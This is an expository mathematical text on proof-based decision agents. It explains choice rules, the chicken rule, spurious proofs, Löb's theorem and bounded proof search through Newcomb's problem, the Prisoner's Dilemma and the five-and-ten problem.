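Critch and colleagues call alphabetical search "terribly inefficient", since the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They point out that the order of the strings makes no difference to their results. If two of their programs cooperate when they find a certain proof, a programmer can put that proof first in the list, and both will finish in a fraction of a second. This trick doesn't help Slepnev's agent as it stands, because the agent goes through the whole list instead of stopping at the first theorem.

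The serious alternative is a heuristic search, which builds a proof in sensible steps and tries the promising ones first. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a recent example for Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every proof. One part of the system proposes the next step based on the goals that remain to be proved, and another estimates how much work is left on the current branch. The system trains on a collection of theorems, not on statements about its own code, but the Newcomb theorems are simple enough that such a system could plausibly prove them. Because a heuristic search skips most strings, it can miss consequence statements that an exhaustive search would find.

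In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that one of their cooperating programs could be built with a heuristic proof search and play against a copy of itself on an ordinary computer, but they left this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized bounded proof search in Lean, which to their knowledge no one had done before. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models, and Lean's core program has checked every theorem in it. It doesn't run the searches, which they describe as finite but "computationally impractical". Instead, they prove in Lean what each program would do. If the proof limit is large enough, this settles the outcome of every pairing among eight programs except two, which depend on an unsolved question about proof length.

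The programs that do run don't search for proofs. *A primer on provability logic* reports that two researchers wrote a program to compute what certain proof-based agents do against each other, and that it was fast enough to verify the examples in a paper on such agents. The program uses provability logic, a small formal language in which "it is provable that" is a basic symbol. Each agent is written as a formula in this language, and the computer can work out whether the formula is true without looking for a proof in Peano arithmetic. Provability in this language has no length limit, so the results don't show how large an N a bounded agent would need.

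## How the agent picks an action from the theorems it finds

The search() function passes its list of pairs (a, u) to choose(), which implements the agent's choice rule. Slepnev and later writers have used four rules. They differ in how much of the search must finish before the agent acts, so some replace all of search(), not just its last line.

### Take the largest number on the list

The rule in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* is the simplest. The agent goes through every proof up to the bound N and then returns the action attached to the largest u.

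```
def choose(theorems):
    if theorems == []:
        return 0
    best_a, best_u = theorems[0]
    for a, u in theorems:
        if u > best_u:
            best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

This exhaustive rule needs the bound N but no oracle or advance list of possible outcomes, because the numbers come from the theorems. Slepnev's post doesn't mention ties. When pairs tie, the code above picks the one with the earliest proof. This doesn't affect the payoff, because the theorem about the action taken is true and utility() returns the same u either way.

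If the list is empty, returning zero is safer than returning a random action. A truly random action would make agent() nondeterministic, so its two calls in Newcomb's problem could return different numbers. Returning zero would also win the million by accident, because utility() treats every number except 2 as taking only the closed box.

An incomplete list is worse than an empty one. The proof about action 1 is probably a little longer than the proof about action 2, since it also has to show that 1 is not 2. If N fell between the two lengths, the agent would find only the pair (2, 1000) and take both boxes without comparing that action with the alternative.

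A reader of the post tried to turn the rule into an axiom that the agent could use inside its proofs: if one action leads to more than another, the agent does not take the other. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 and 2 as the only actions, this soon produces a contradiction:

1. agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000,000, and agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000. By the axiom, agent() does not return 2, so it returns 1.
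2. Since agent() does not return 2, agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000,000,000, by the principle of explosion.
3. A billion is more than a million. By the axiom, agent() does not return 1.

Another commenter replied that a rule for turning arguments into actions must stay outside the theory in which the agent finds the arguments. PA can still prove things about choose(), because its code is part of the source text. This is harmless because choose() compares only pairs with proofs of up to N symbols, whereas the axiom compares all the implications that hold, including the spurious ones.

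The rule also assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is larger. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, but *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that it isn't always possible for real numbers. If two programs endlessly print the digits of two equal numbers, reading more digits will never show that the numbers are equal. The post proposes searching for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies utility() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, and returning the action with the largest u found within a time limit. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then finds many weak theorems, such as "agent() = 1 implies utility() ≥ 5", but the largest u is still 1,000,000.

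If PA is sound, the agent receives at least the utility u in the theorem it acted on, but it may miss the best action. Suppose action 1 is worth π and action 2 is worth 3.14. If time runs out when the agent has proved that action 2 is worth at least 3.14 but only that action 1 is worth at least 3.1, it takes action 2.

### Find one theorem for each action

Slepnev came to dislike the bound N, which he called "a magic constant in the code", because nothing in the text of utility() determines it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes the bound. Its agent can call provable(), which uses a halting oracle to check whether a given statement has a proof of any length in PA.

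```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        if provable("agent() ≠ a"):
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find a u with provable("agent() = a implies utility() = u")
        if there is none: break down and cry
        value[a] = u
    return the a with the largest value[a]
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once. Slepnev describes this as playing chicken with the universe, and Benson-Tilsen credits the step to Nesov. If PA is sound, the agent never acts on the rule, because doing so would make a theorem of PA false. The rule is meant to keep spurious proofs out of the second loop.

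If the agent finds no theorem giving an action's utility, Slepnev has it break down and cry, "because the universe is unfair". A commenter proposed counting such an action as worth zero instead. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but was reluctant to call the result optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Using zero also means that adding 10 to every payoff can change what the agent does, even though it doesn't change which outcomes are better. An agent that can prove only that action 1 yields −5 would take action 2, whose utility is unknown. With 10 added to every payoff, it would take action 1, which now yields 5.

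Benson-Tilsen studies the same rule without the chicken step. For each action, his agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA can prove. It breaks ties by taking the highest-numbered action. He assumes transparency, which guarantees a theorem for every action, so the agent needs no default. He proves that an order guarantees the best result, whatever the actions are worth, if and only if it starts with the best possible outcome for every action.

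Slepnev also found a version that needs neither an oracle nor a bound fixed in advance. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), the agent works as follows:

1. Search through proofs, shortest first, until there is a consequence theorem for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof used.
2. Search all proofs of up to 10^L symbols for one that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
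3. Otherwise, return the action with the largest u from step 1.

If even one action has no theorem, step 1 never ends. Step 2 is the chicken rule again, with a limit on proof length that depends on what the agent has already found. If L is 100, the limit is 10^100 symbols. A reader asked whether L + 1 would work as well, and the reply was that it probably would in practice. A faster-growing limit makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

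### Start from the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein give the agent a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and let it stop at the first success.

```
def agent():
    for u in outcomes:
        for a in actions:
            if provable("agent() = a implies utility() = u"):
                return a
    return actions[0]
```

Under this rule, if two actions provably lead to the same best outcome, the agent takes the one that comes first in the order of actions. When PA proves nothing about the actions' outcomes, the agent again returns the first action. This rule, too, needs a halting oracle.

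Given the same theorems and a complete list of outcomes, this rule and the exhaustive one pick the same action, except perhaps in a tie, because both find the largest u with a theorem. Listing the outcomes lets the agent drop the bound N. Without a bound, an exhaustive search never finishes collecting theorems, but with two actions and four outcomes, this rule has only eight statements to check. However, someone must know the outcomes beforehand. If the list for Newcomb's problem left out 1,000,000, the agent would pass over the theorem about the closed box and take both boxes.

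### Act on one proof that an action is best

The remaining rule, from Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), involves no search. The agent receives a proof P as input and only has to check it.

```
def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
            agent(Q()) = a implies utility() = u, and
            agent(Q()) ≠ a implies utility() ≤ u:
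        return a
    do whatever
```

The two halves together amount to a claim that a is optimal, because it yields u and no other action yields more. Q is the program that produces the proof, and utility() calls agent(Q()). Slepnev first wrote the statement about agent(P), but then P would have to contain its own complete text, which neither a proof nor a program can do. P can contain the text of Q, because Q can be much shorter than the proof it produces.

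This rule needs no bound, oracle or list of outcomes, and checking a single proof is fast. If two actions are equally good, the agent takes the one in the proof. If the proof is invalid, the instruction is "do whatever", so the programmer can fall back on one of the other rules. In Newcomb's problem, a suitable proof would show that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that no other number agent() might return yields more. However, the agent's choice depends completely on Q, because a valid proof of this form can also exist for a worse action.

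### Newcomb's problem

For both runs, let 1 and 2 be the only permitted actions, so that the agent ignores theorems about other numbers. (Otherwise it would also find that agent() = 3 implies utility() = 1,000,000, which is a tie.)

Under the exhaustive rule, with N large enough, the list contains the two pairs that have genuine proofs, (1, 1000000) and (2, 1000). Action 1 has the larger number, so the agent returns 1 and utility() returns 1,000,000. Any other pair would need a spurious proof. If PA is sound, no such pair can decide the choice, because the agent would then act on it and PA would have proved something false.

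For the rule that starts from the best outcome, the sorted list is 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0. It can include 1,001,000 even though utility() never returns it. The run takes three checks:

1. Does agent() = 1 imply utility() = 1,001,000? PA has no proof. If it had one, the agent would return 1 on the spot and receive 1,000,000, and the theorem would be false.
2. Does agent() = 2 imply utility() = 1,001,000? Again there is no proof, since the agent would return 2 and receive 1,000.
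3. Does agent() = 1 imply utility() = 1,000,000? PA proves this from the code of utility(), and the agent returns 1.

This agent finds a single theorem. It never gets as far as checking what taking both boxes would yield.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the game that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. When the opponent runs the same program, the world looks like this, with C and D standing for the numbers 1 and 2:

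```
def utility():
    mine = agent()
    other = agent()
    if mine == C:
        return 2 if other == C else 0
    return 3 if other == C else 1
```

The number returned is the first player's payoff alone, so the agent has no concern for its opponent.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting here, just as it recommends taking both boxes. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p, defecting yields 2p + 1 on average and cooperating yields only 2p. Two copies that reason this way each get 1.

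The proof-based agent has no fixed p to work with. Its proofs run as they do for Newcomb's problem. Both calls return the same action, so assuming agent() = C gives 2 and assuming agent() = D gives 1. No genuine proof leads to 3 or 0, because the two calls would have to return different actions. The exhaustive rule therefore works from this list:

- agent() = C implies utility() = 2
- agent() = D implies utility() = 1

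It returns C, and so does the copy. Each player gets 2.

With the outcomes sorted as 3, 2, 1, 0, the other rule runs as follows:

| Outcome | Action | Does PA prove that the action implies the outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | no | continue |
| 3 | D | no | continue |
| 2 | C | yes | return C |

The first answer is "no" for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. If PA proved that cooperating yields 3, the agent would cooperate and get 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The fact that a cooperator can't get 3 is not enough to justify the answer. Soares and Fallenstein warn in a footnote that if PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove that cooperating yields 3, by the principle of explosion.

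C is also the action that this agent returns by default, but its cooperation doesn't depend on C coming first in the list of actions. If D came first, the agent would check two statements about D, find no proof of either, and still return C.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* claims the same result for the rule that finds one theorem for each action, and the proof is nearly identical to the one for Newcomb's problem.

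All this depends on the same program doing both the searching and the acting. Soares and Fallenstein also apply their algorithm to a program that always returns Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. The algorithm starts with outcome 3. Suppose it tries Med before High. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that returning Med implies an outcome of 3, and the algorithm names Med as the best action. Nothing refutes the spurious theorem this time, because the program returns Low whatever the algorithm recommends.

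## Why the best theorem found turns out to be true

The agent takes only one action, so most of the theorems on its list have false premises. But as long as PA is consistent, the theorem with the largest u always has a true premise and a true conclusion. As Slepnev explains in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent first picks this theorem and then returns the action in its premise, which makes the premise true. The conclusion must then be true as well.

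### The proof

The claim is about the exhaustive rule, which searches all proofs of up to N symbols and takes the largest u.

**Suppose that PA is consistent, that utility() stops, and that the agent finds at least one consequence statement. If (a, u) is the pair it chooses, then utility() returns u.**

Since u is the largest number on the list, utility() returns at least as much as any theorem on the list gives for any action. The proof relies on PA proving the result of every finished computation, which is an instance of Σ1-completeness.

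1. The pair (a, u) is on the list, so PA proves that agent() = a implies utility() = u.
2. The agent returns a, because the choice rule picked that pair. Its run is finite, so PA proves that agent() = a.
3. By modus ponens, PA proves that utility() = u.
4. utility() stops and returns some number v, so PA proves that utility() = v.
5. PA also proves that no program returns two different numbers. If v were not u, PA would therefore prove a contradiction. PA is consistent, so v = u.

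The proof in step 2 is the complete record of the agent's run. It is far too long for the agent to find, but the argument only requires that it exist. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that "utility() = 1,000,000" must then have been a theorem all along, and that decision-making depends on being unable to see all of a theory's theorems from its axioms.

In Newcomb's problem, if N is large enough for the agent to find both genuine theorems, the list contains the pair (1, 1000000). The largest u is therefore at least 1,000,000, and utility() returns at least that much. It never returns more, so it returns exactly 1,000,000, and the agent has not taken both boxes. This argument doesn't require inspecting the rest of the list. If PA proved that taking both boxes yields 5,000,000, the agent would take both and receive 1,000, and PA would be inconsistent.

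### No short proof that the agent will not take an action

The theorem has a corollary about what PA can prove about the agent.

**Under the same assumptions, no proof well short of N shows that agent() ≠ b, for any action b that the agent may take.**

1. Suppose PA has such a proof. Let v be the number that utility() actually returns.
2. By the principle of explosion, a few more lines turn it into a proof that agent() = b implies utility() = v + 1.
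3. If the longer proof still fits within N symbols, the pair (b, v + 1) is on the agent's list.
4. By the theorem, utility() then returns at least v + 1. But it returns v.

According to Slepnev's post, an agent that derived a contradiction from one of its premises would "imagine" an arbitrarily high utility and output the corresponding action, "which would prove the Peano axioms inconsistent or something".

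"Well short" means short by the length of the extra lines in step 2. These lines contain a consequence statement, which includes the numbers e and w. Those numbers encode the two programs, including the proof checker, so the gap is probably tens of thousands of symbols. The gap hardly grows with N, so it is a tiny part of the range when N is large.

The corollary also rules out a short proof of what the agent will do, since a proof that agent() = 1 immediately gives a proof that agent() ≠ 2. The corollary doesn't cover numbers that the agent ignores. If choose() considers only actions 1 and 2, PA can quickly prove from its code that agent() ≠ 3. The resulting theorems about action 3 don't affect the agent's choice, because the agent discards them.

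### The reader's version

In the comments on the 2010 post, a reader spelled out the argument in a different way. Let x be the action that the agent takes and y the other one, and let Ux and Uy be the greatest utilities the agent proves for them. The reader's argument then runs:

1. The agent chose x, so Ux is at least Uy.
2. "agent() = x" is true. If the agent's reasoning is consistent, Ux is therefore the only utility provable for x.
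3. Suppose two different utilities were provable for y. Then "agent() = y" would imply a contradiction, and so it would imply a utility larger than Ux. This is impossible by step 1.
4. So each action has only one provable utility. In Newcomb's problem, these are 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent returns 1.

Another reader said that step 3 had greatly clarified the post. Step 3 covers the action that the agent doesn't take, which the central theorem does not. But it needs a limit on proof length, which the reader left out. The agent returns 1, so PA proves that agent() ≠ 2 by a long proof that traces the run. PA therefore also proves that if the agent takes both boxes, it gets five million, or any other sum.

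The argument works once we account for proof lengths. Suppose a proof of g symbols shows that both boxes yield 1,000, their true value, and a proof of h symbols gives them a different value. Together, the two prove that agent() ≠ 2 in little more than g + h symbols. By the corollary, that length can't be much less than N, so h is at least roughly N − g. If g is small compared with N, a false value for both boxes can appear only among the very longest proofs the agent examines. Even then it does no harm, because by the central theorem it can't exceed 1,000,000.

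### Why the agent cannot use this argument

The reader who praised the argument asked why the agent couldn't use it too. If the agent could work out that agent() = 1, as we just did, it would conclude that agent() ≠ 2, derive from this that taking both boxes yields a billion, and take both boxes.

The reader then found the answer. Our argument assumed that PA is consistent. Written out in PA, it proves only this statement:

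**If PA is consistent, then agent() = 1.**

To prove "agent() = 1" by itself, the agent would also need a proof that PA is consistent. It can't find one because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can recognize proves its own consistency.

The agent gives us a way to prove Gödel's theorem for PA. Suppose PA is consistent and has a proof of its own consistency that is k symbols long. Combining this with the proof of the statement in bold gives a proof that agent() = 1. The proof of the bold statement grows only slowly with N, because N appears in it as a numeral and the proof doesn't have to list the strings that the agent checks. So for a large enough N, the combined proof is much shorter than N. By the corollary, no such proof exists, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

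The same obstacle came up when another commenter tried to extend the agent to games between two different programs. Suppose there is a short proof that the first agent cooperates exactly when the second does. Then cooperating gives the first agent the payoff for mutual cooperation, and defecting gives it the lower payoff for mutual defection. The commenter wanted the agents to conclude, inside their own proofs, that they would both cooperate. Slepnev replied that a proof that an agent makes a particular choice must also show that the agent won't find another proof with a higher payoff. This amounts to assuming that the agent's proof checker is consistent, which he called "a no go". The commenter agreed that, as far as PA can prove, the agent might also find a proof that defecting yields 42.

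None of this prevents the agent from acting well. It has to find the theorems and follow its choice rule, but it doesn't have to prove that the rule is good. As a commenter said of a related program, "the agent doesn't need to write its own algorithm, we are writing it". The programmer can believe that PA is consistent without a proof in PA.

Adding the missing assumption as an axiom would not solve the problem. An agent that searched for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent could work out what an agent limited to PA would do. But to predict itself, it would need to prove that the stronger theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. We could also use the diagonal lemma to write an axiom which states that the whole theory, including this axiom, is consistent. The resulting theory would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. With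 a large enough N, an agent that used it would find "theorems" with enormous utilities for every action.

### Consistency up to a given length

PA can't prove that it is consistent, but it can prove that there is no short proof of a contradiction in PA. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) uses the term "finite consistency statement" for the claim that no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. If PA is consistent, even a very weak theory can prove this statement for each fixed n by checking the finitely many strings of that length or shorter.

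A related fact puzzled a commenter on Slepnev's post. PA can prove the consistency of any given finite set of its axioms, and a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so it seems that PA should be able to prove itself consistent. The reply was that PA has a separate proof for each finite set but no proof that every such set is consistent. Likewise, it has a separate proof for each n but no single proof for all n.

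This leaves open whether the agent could use a finite consistency statement in place of full consistency. The answer depends on how long the proofs are. Checking every string takes a proof whose length grows exponentially with n, but there are much shorter ones. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the known limits:

- Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero.
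- Pudlák improved this lower bound to the order of n/log² n, for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object it has shown to exist.
- Pudlák also proved an upper bound. For PA, there are proofs whose length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. For some theories with finitely many axioms, the length grows only in proportion to n.

The lower bounds come from an idea much like the corollary. A sentence that means "I have no proof of n symbols or fewer" is true, so any proof of it is longer than n symbols. But a short proof derives it from a finite consistency statement, so that statement can't have a very short proof. In Newcomb's problem, "agent() ≠ 2" is likewise true but has no proof much shorter than N.

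For n = 1,000,000, the bound n/log² n is about 2,500 symbols, if we ignore a constant factor and use logarithms to base 2. So the lower bounds don't rule out a PA proof of fewer than n symbols that PA has no proof of a contradiction of up to n symbols. The upper bound guarantees that, if N is large, the agent's search includes proofs of finite consistency statements for n up to at least some root of N.

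These proofs still don't help the agent predict itself. The contradiction in the central proof includes a record of the agent's whole run, which has more than 30^N symbols if the proof language has 30 symbols. The agent would have to rule out contradictions of that length. By Friedman's bound, a proof that does so has at least 30^(εN) symbols, which is far more than N when N is large.

Pudlák's method probably gives a shorter proof, though still one too long for the agent to find. A proof of limited length contains only sentences of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those. PA can then show that proofs of up to N symbols have only true conclusions. Applying this to the agent's list should give a proof that agent() = 1 whose length is polynomial in N, much shorter than a record of the run. If so, the shortest proof that the agent won't take both boxes has a length between roughly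 N and that polynomial. A second program with a larger bound could find that proof and predict the agent's action without repeating the agent's search.

Such a prediction is probably harder if the agent uses a stronger theory than the program that predicts it. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of a theory S, then the lengths of the shortest S-proofs of T's finite consistency statements have no polynomial bound. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that when T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent, a brute-force search for contradictions gives S-proofs of these statements, but they are exponentially long. The conjecture will be hard to prove, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

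### The code must be the agent's own

Step 2 of the central proof requires that the theorems be about the same program that runs the search. Slepnev's post warns that the method fails badly when one agent applies it to another.

Soares and Fallenstein misled their own algorithm with a program that always returns Low, and the same program can mislead the exhaustive search. Suppose we give the search this program's text in place of the agent's own. PA proves in a few lines that the program returns neither Med nor High. From this it can prove that Med yields 3, that Med yields 300, and the same for any other number that fits into a proof of N symbols. It can prove the same things about High. If we allow only the utilities that occur in this world (3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low), Med and High tie at 3. The search then picks the one whose proof comes first, which may well be Med.

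The central proof stops at step 2, which requires the program to return Med. The program returns Low, so no contradiction arises. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this can happen with any program that provably doesn't take some action.

They then argue that a program searching for proofs about itself escapes the problem. For their rule, which starts from the best outcome, the argument runs:

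1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list.
2. So the agent stops at the best outcome. It returns either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome.
3. It can't return a, since PA proves that it doesn't. So it returns another action, and that action really does lead to the best outcome.
4. If there is no such action a, there is nothing for the principle of explosion to work on, and the agent finds only genuine implications.

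Both cases can occur in the High, Med and Low world. If the rule checks High first, the agent finds a proof that High yields 3 and returns High. PA can verify this computation, so it proves that agent() ≠ Med and therefore, vacuously, that Med yields 3. But the agent stops before it reaches that theorem. If the rule checks Med first, PA has no proof that Med yields 3, since the agent would act on the proof and receive 2. The agent then checks High and returns it.

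### Consistent but unsound theories

Soares and Fallenstein write that their argument follows from the consistency of PA. For an agent with a halting oracle, consistency is not quite enough, and Benson-Tilsen assumes soundness in his proofs. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory, T, that is consistent but unsound.

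Suppose the agent searches for proofs in T. It has two actions, X, which yields 2, and Y, which yields 1. Its list of outcomes is 3, 2, 1, and it checks X before Y.

1. T contains PA, so T proves that T is inconsistent too. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves that "agent() = X implies utility() = 3" has a proof in T.
2. By the choice rule, the agent returns X if that statement has a proof. So T proves that agent() = X, and hence that agent() ≠ Y.
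3. By the principle of explosion, T proves that Y yields 3.
4. In the actual run, the oracle finds no proof that X yields 3, because T proves that the agent takes X and gets 2, and T is consistent. It does find a proof that Y yields 3. The agent returns Y and receives 1.

The agent takes the worse action, and the theorem it acted on is false. This can't happen to the bounded agent, because every "yes" or "no" in its run is the result of a finite computation, and T proves the correct result each time. The false axiom implies that a proof of a contradiction exists, but T also proves, by checking, that no such proof has N symbols or fewer. So the central theorem holds for T just as it does for PA.

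T also shows why the theorem requires utility() to stop. Suppose utility() searches for a contradiction in PA and returns 7 when it finds one. It runs forever, but T proves that utility() = 7, so an agent that used T would add a utility of 7 to its list for every action. We can drop the requirement for a sound theory such as PA, because everything PA proves is true. The chosen theorem is therefore true, and if utility() returns u, it has stopped.

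### The actions that the agent does not take

The central theorem covers one entry on the list. Soon after the post appeared, a commenter raised the case of an agent that finds these two theorems:

- agent() = 1 implies utility() = 5
- agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000

By the central theorem, the agent returns 2 and utility() returns 1,000. The theorem doesn't establish what utility() would have returned if the agent had returned 1. The number 5 could come from the code of utility(), or it could be spurious, with a real payoff of a million. In both cases, "if the agent returns 1, utility() returns 5" is true because the agent doesn't return 1, and the agent has received the largest number on its list. The commenter held that "if the agent had returned 1, utility() would be 5" has no clear meaning here beyond the fact that the search found the theorem.

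This list can't occur in Newcomb's problem with a large N, because the genuine theorem gives action 1 a utility of 1,000,000. The agent is protected by having this theorem on the list, not by the central theorem. The central theorem guarantees that the agent gets the utility given by its best theorem, but the list could still understate what the other actions would yield.

All the claims about actions not taken are true, so the agent can tell them apart only by which ones it can prove within its bound. PA has a short proof that taking both boxes yields 1,000, while its proofs of other values are nearly as long as N or longer. This explains why the agent's comparison comes out right. Whether it also gives a meaning to "if the agent had taken both boxes" is a separate question. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that implications are the right way to formalize such suppositions, and they find the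 algorithm's failures with other programs "troubling". Another commenter on Slepnev's post concluded that the difference between truth and provability "is actually the heart of decision theory".

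## What goes wrong when the search stops early or someone else picks the proofs

The agent can rely on the number in its best theorem, but the numbers it has for its other actions may be too low, so it may pass over a better action and never find out. This can happen even in a world with no predictor and no copy of the agent.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. Action 1 takes the five and action 2 takes the ten.

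```
def utility():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Both actions have short, genuine proofs that just trace the code of utility(). Under the exhaustive rule, the agent finds both proofs if N is large enough, and takes the ten. Now suppose the programmer, to save time, lets the agent stop once it has one theorem for each action.

```
def agent():
    value = {}
    for each consequence theorem (a, u) the search finds:
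        if a is not in value:
            value[a] = u
        if every action is in value:
            return the a with the largest value[a]
```

If the theorems turn up in an unlucky order, the run goes like this:

1. The search finds "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 5". The agent records 5 for action 1.
2. The search finds "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0". The agent records 0 for action 2.
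3. Every action now has a number, so the search stops. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 1.
4. utility() returns 5.

The theorem in step 2 is true, even though it looks like an error. The agent acts on the theorem and does not take the ten, which makes the premise false and the theorem true. PA can also prove the theorem, because the record of the run is a proof that agent() ≠ 2, and the theorem follows from that by the principle of explosion.

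A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* proposed this rule and argued that spurious proofs could not affect it, because the best theorem on the list always has a true premise. Slepnev replied with the example above, which shows that a spurious theorem can cause a bad choice without winning the comparison, by taking the place of the genuine theorem about the better action.

The same weakness appears in Newcomb's problem. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, imagines a contrived proof system whose first two theorems are that taking only the closed box yields 0 and that taking both yields 1,000. An agent that stops there takes both boxes, which makes the first theorem true. The system proves nothing false, and the agent goes wrong because of the order of the theorems.

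The only proof of the spurious theorem so far uses the complete record of the agent's run, so the agent can't find that proof before the run ends. The failure matters only if a shorter proof exists, and Löb's theorem provides one in some cases.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability: does it have a proof? Martin Löb answered yes in 1955, by way of a more general result:

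**If PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S.**

Accepting the statement "if S is provable in PA, then S" means trusting PA about S. Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts the statement for every S, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when PA also proves S. When S is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

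A program that Slepnev posted in 2010 as Cousin it shows the theorem at work. It looks for a proof of its own output.

```
def main():
    if proves("main() == 1", nmax): return 1
    if proves("main() == 2", nmax): return 2
    if proves("main() == 3", nmax): return 3
    return 0
```

Here proves() searches all proofs up to length nmax. It is hard to guess what main() returns. It might find a proof that it returns 1 and so return 1, or find no proof of anything and return 0, and neither outcome contains a contradiction.

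We can use Löb's theorem to decide between them. Let S be "main() = 1". The first line of the program makes main() return 1 if S has a proof. PA can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" from the code, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The program finds the proof and returns 1.

Slepnev's own argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, which begins with a sentence B that means "if B is provable, then S". The diagonal lemma provides it. The reasoning, all of which PA can carry out, is:

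1. Suppose B is provable. Then "if B is provable, then S" is provable too, because it is equivalent to B.
2. If B is provable, then "B is provable" is itself provable, since PA can check the proof of B line by line.
3. From 1 and 2, if B is provable, then S is provable.
4. If S is provable, then S. (For main(), this comes from its first line.) So if B is provable, then S.
5. Line 4 is what B means, so we have now proved B.
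6. B is provable, so by line 4, S.

main() searches only up to nmax, so each "provable" in this argument needs a length limit. Slepnev uses six limits, all smaller than nmax. The critical one applies to B, because it has to be large enough to cover the proof of B in lines 1 to 5, and that proof mentions the limits. A reader asked whether this might push the limit for B above nmax. Slepnev had only "a very rough" answer: the length of the proof depends on how many symbols it takes to write the limits down, not on how large they are. A number like 10^1000 takes few symbols to write. Cousin it also warned, when he first posted the puzzle, that he had studied the subject for only four days. The idea was sound, and researchers later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

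The order of the lines in main() matters. If the program searched for a proof of "main() = 2" first, the same argument would show that it returns 2. In the current order, the argument fails for 2 because a proof of "main() = 2" makes the program return 2 only if it has not already found a proof of "main() = 1", and the code does not obviously rule out that earlier proof.

### How an agent can prove that it takes the five

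Benson-Tilsen uses Löb's theorem to derive the failure in the five-and-ten problem. His agent compares one theorem for each action. The argument about it in PA is as follows, with asterisks marking the two steps that require knowing the search order.

1. agent() = 1 implies utility() = 5. This has a genuine proof, and PA proves that it does.
2. (*) The agent finds that proof.
3. Suppose "agent() = 1" is provable. Then "agent() ≠ 2" is provable.
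4. Then "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0" is provable as well, by the principle of explosion.
5. (*) Then the agent finds this theorem and records 0 for action 2.
6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 1.
7. Lines 3 to 6 show that if "agent() = 1" is provable, then agent() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that agent() = 1.

If PA is sound, the agent does return 1, and it receives 5. The argument never mentions the ten dollars that action 2 pays.

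Both marked steps infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it. For step 5, PA must also prove that the agent finds the spurious theorem first, because the genuine theorem, that action 2 yields 10, has a proof too. Benson-Tilsen points out that the marked steps can't always be available. If they were, we could swap the two actions and prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

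An agent with a simple search order makes the steps available. Benson-Tilsen's own agent has one: for each action, it records the first utility in a fixed list that PA can prove. Its halting oracle ensures that it finds whatever is provable. He shows that its choice depends only on the true utilities and on the value it tries first for each action. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. His result gives these choices in the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to action 2:

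| Value tried first for the five | Tries 0 first for the ten | Tries 5 first for the ten | Tries 10 first for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 5 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 10 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |

The agent goes wrong only if the search starts at 0 for the ten and at a higher value for the five. When it starts at 0 for both, Löb's theorem implies that the agent takes the ten, though it records a spurious 0 for the five. Suppose "agent() ≠ 1" is provable. Then the agent records 0 for the five and either 0 or 10 for the ten. Since it breaks ties in favor of action 2, it returns 2. So if "agent() ≠ 1" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

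### A supplier of valid proofs

An agent that checks a single proof and then acts on it avoids the search, but it leaves the choice of proof to someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how much power this gives to the supplier. A program Q supplies the proof, and the agent returns any action that a valid proof shows to be best. The world is the five-and-ten problem again:

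```
def utility():
    if agent(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Let X be the statement that the five is the better choice:

**agent(Q()) = 1 implies utility() = 5, and agent(Q()) ≠ 1 implies utility() ≤ 5.**

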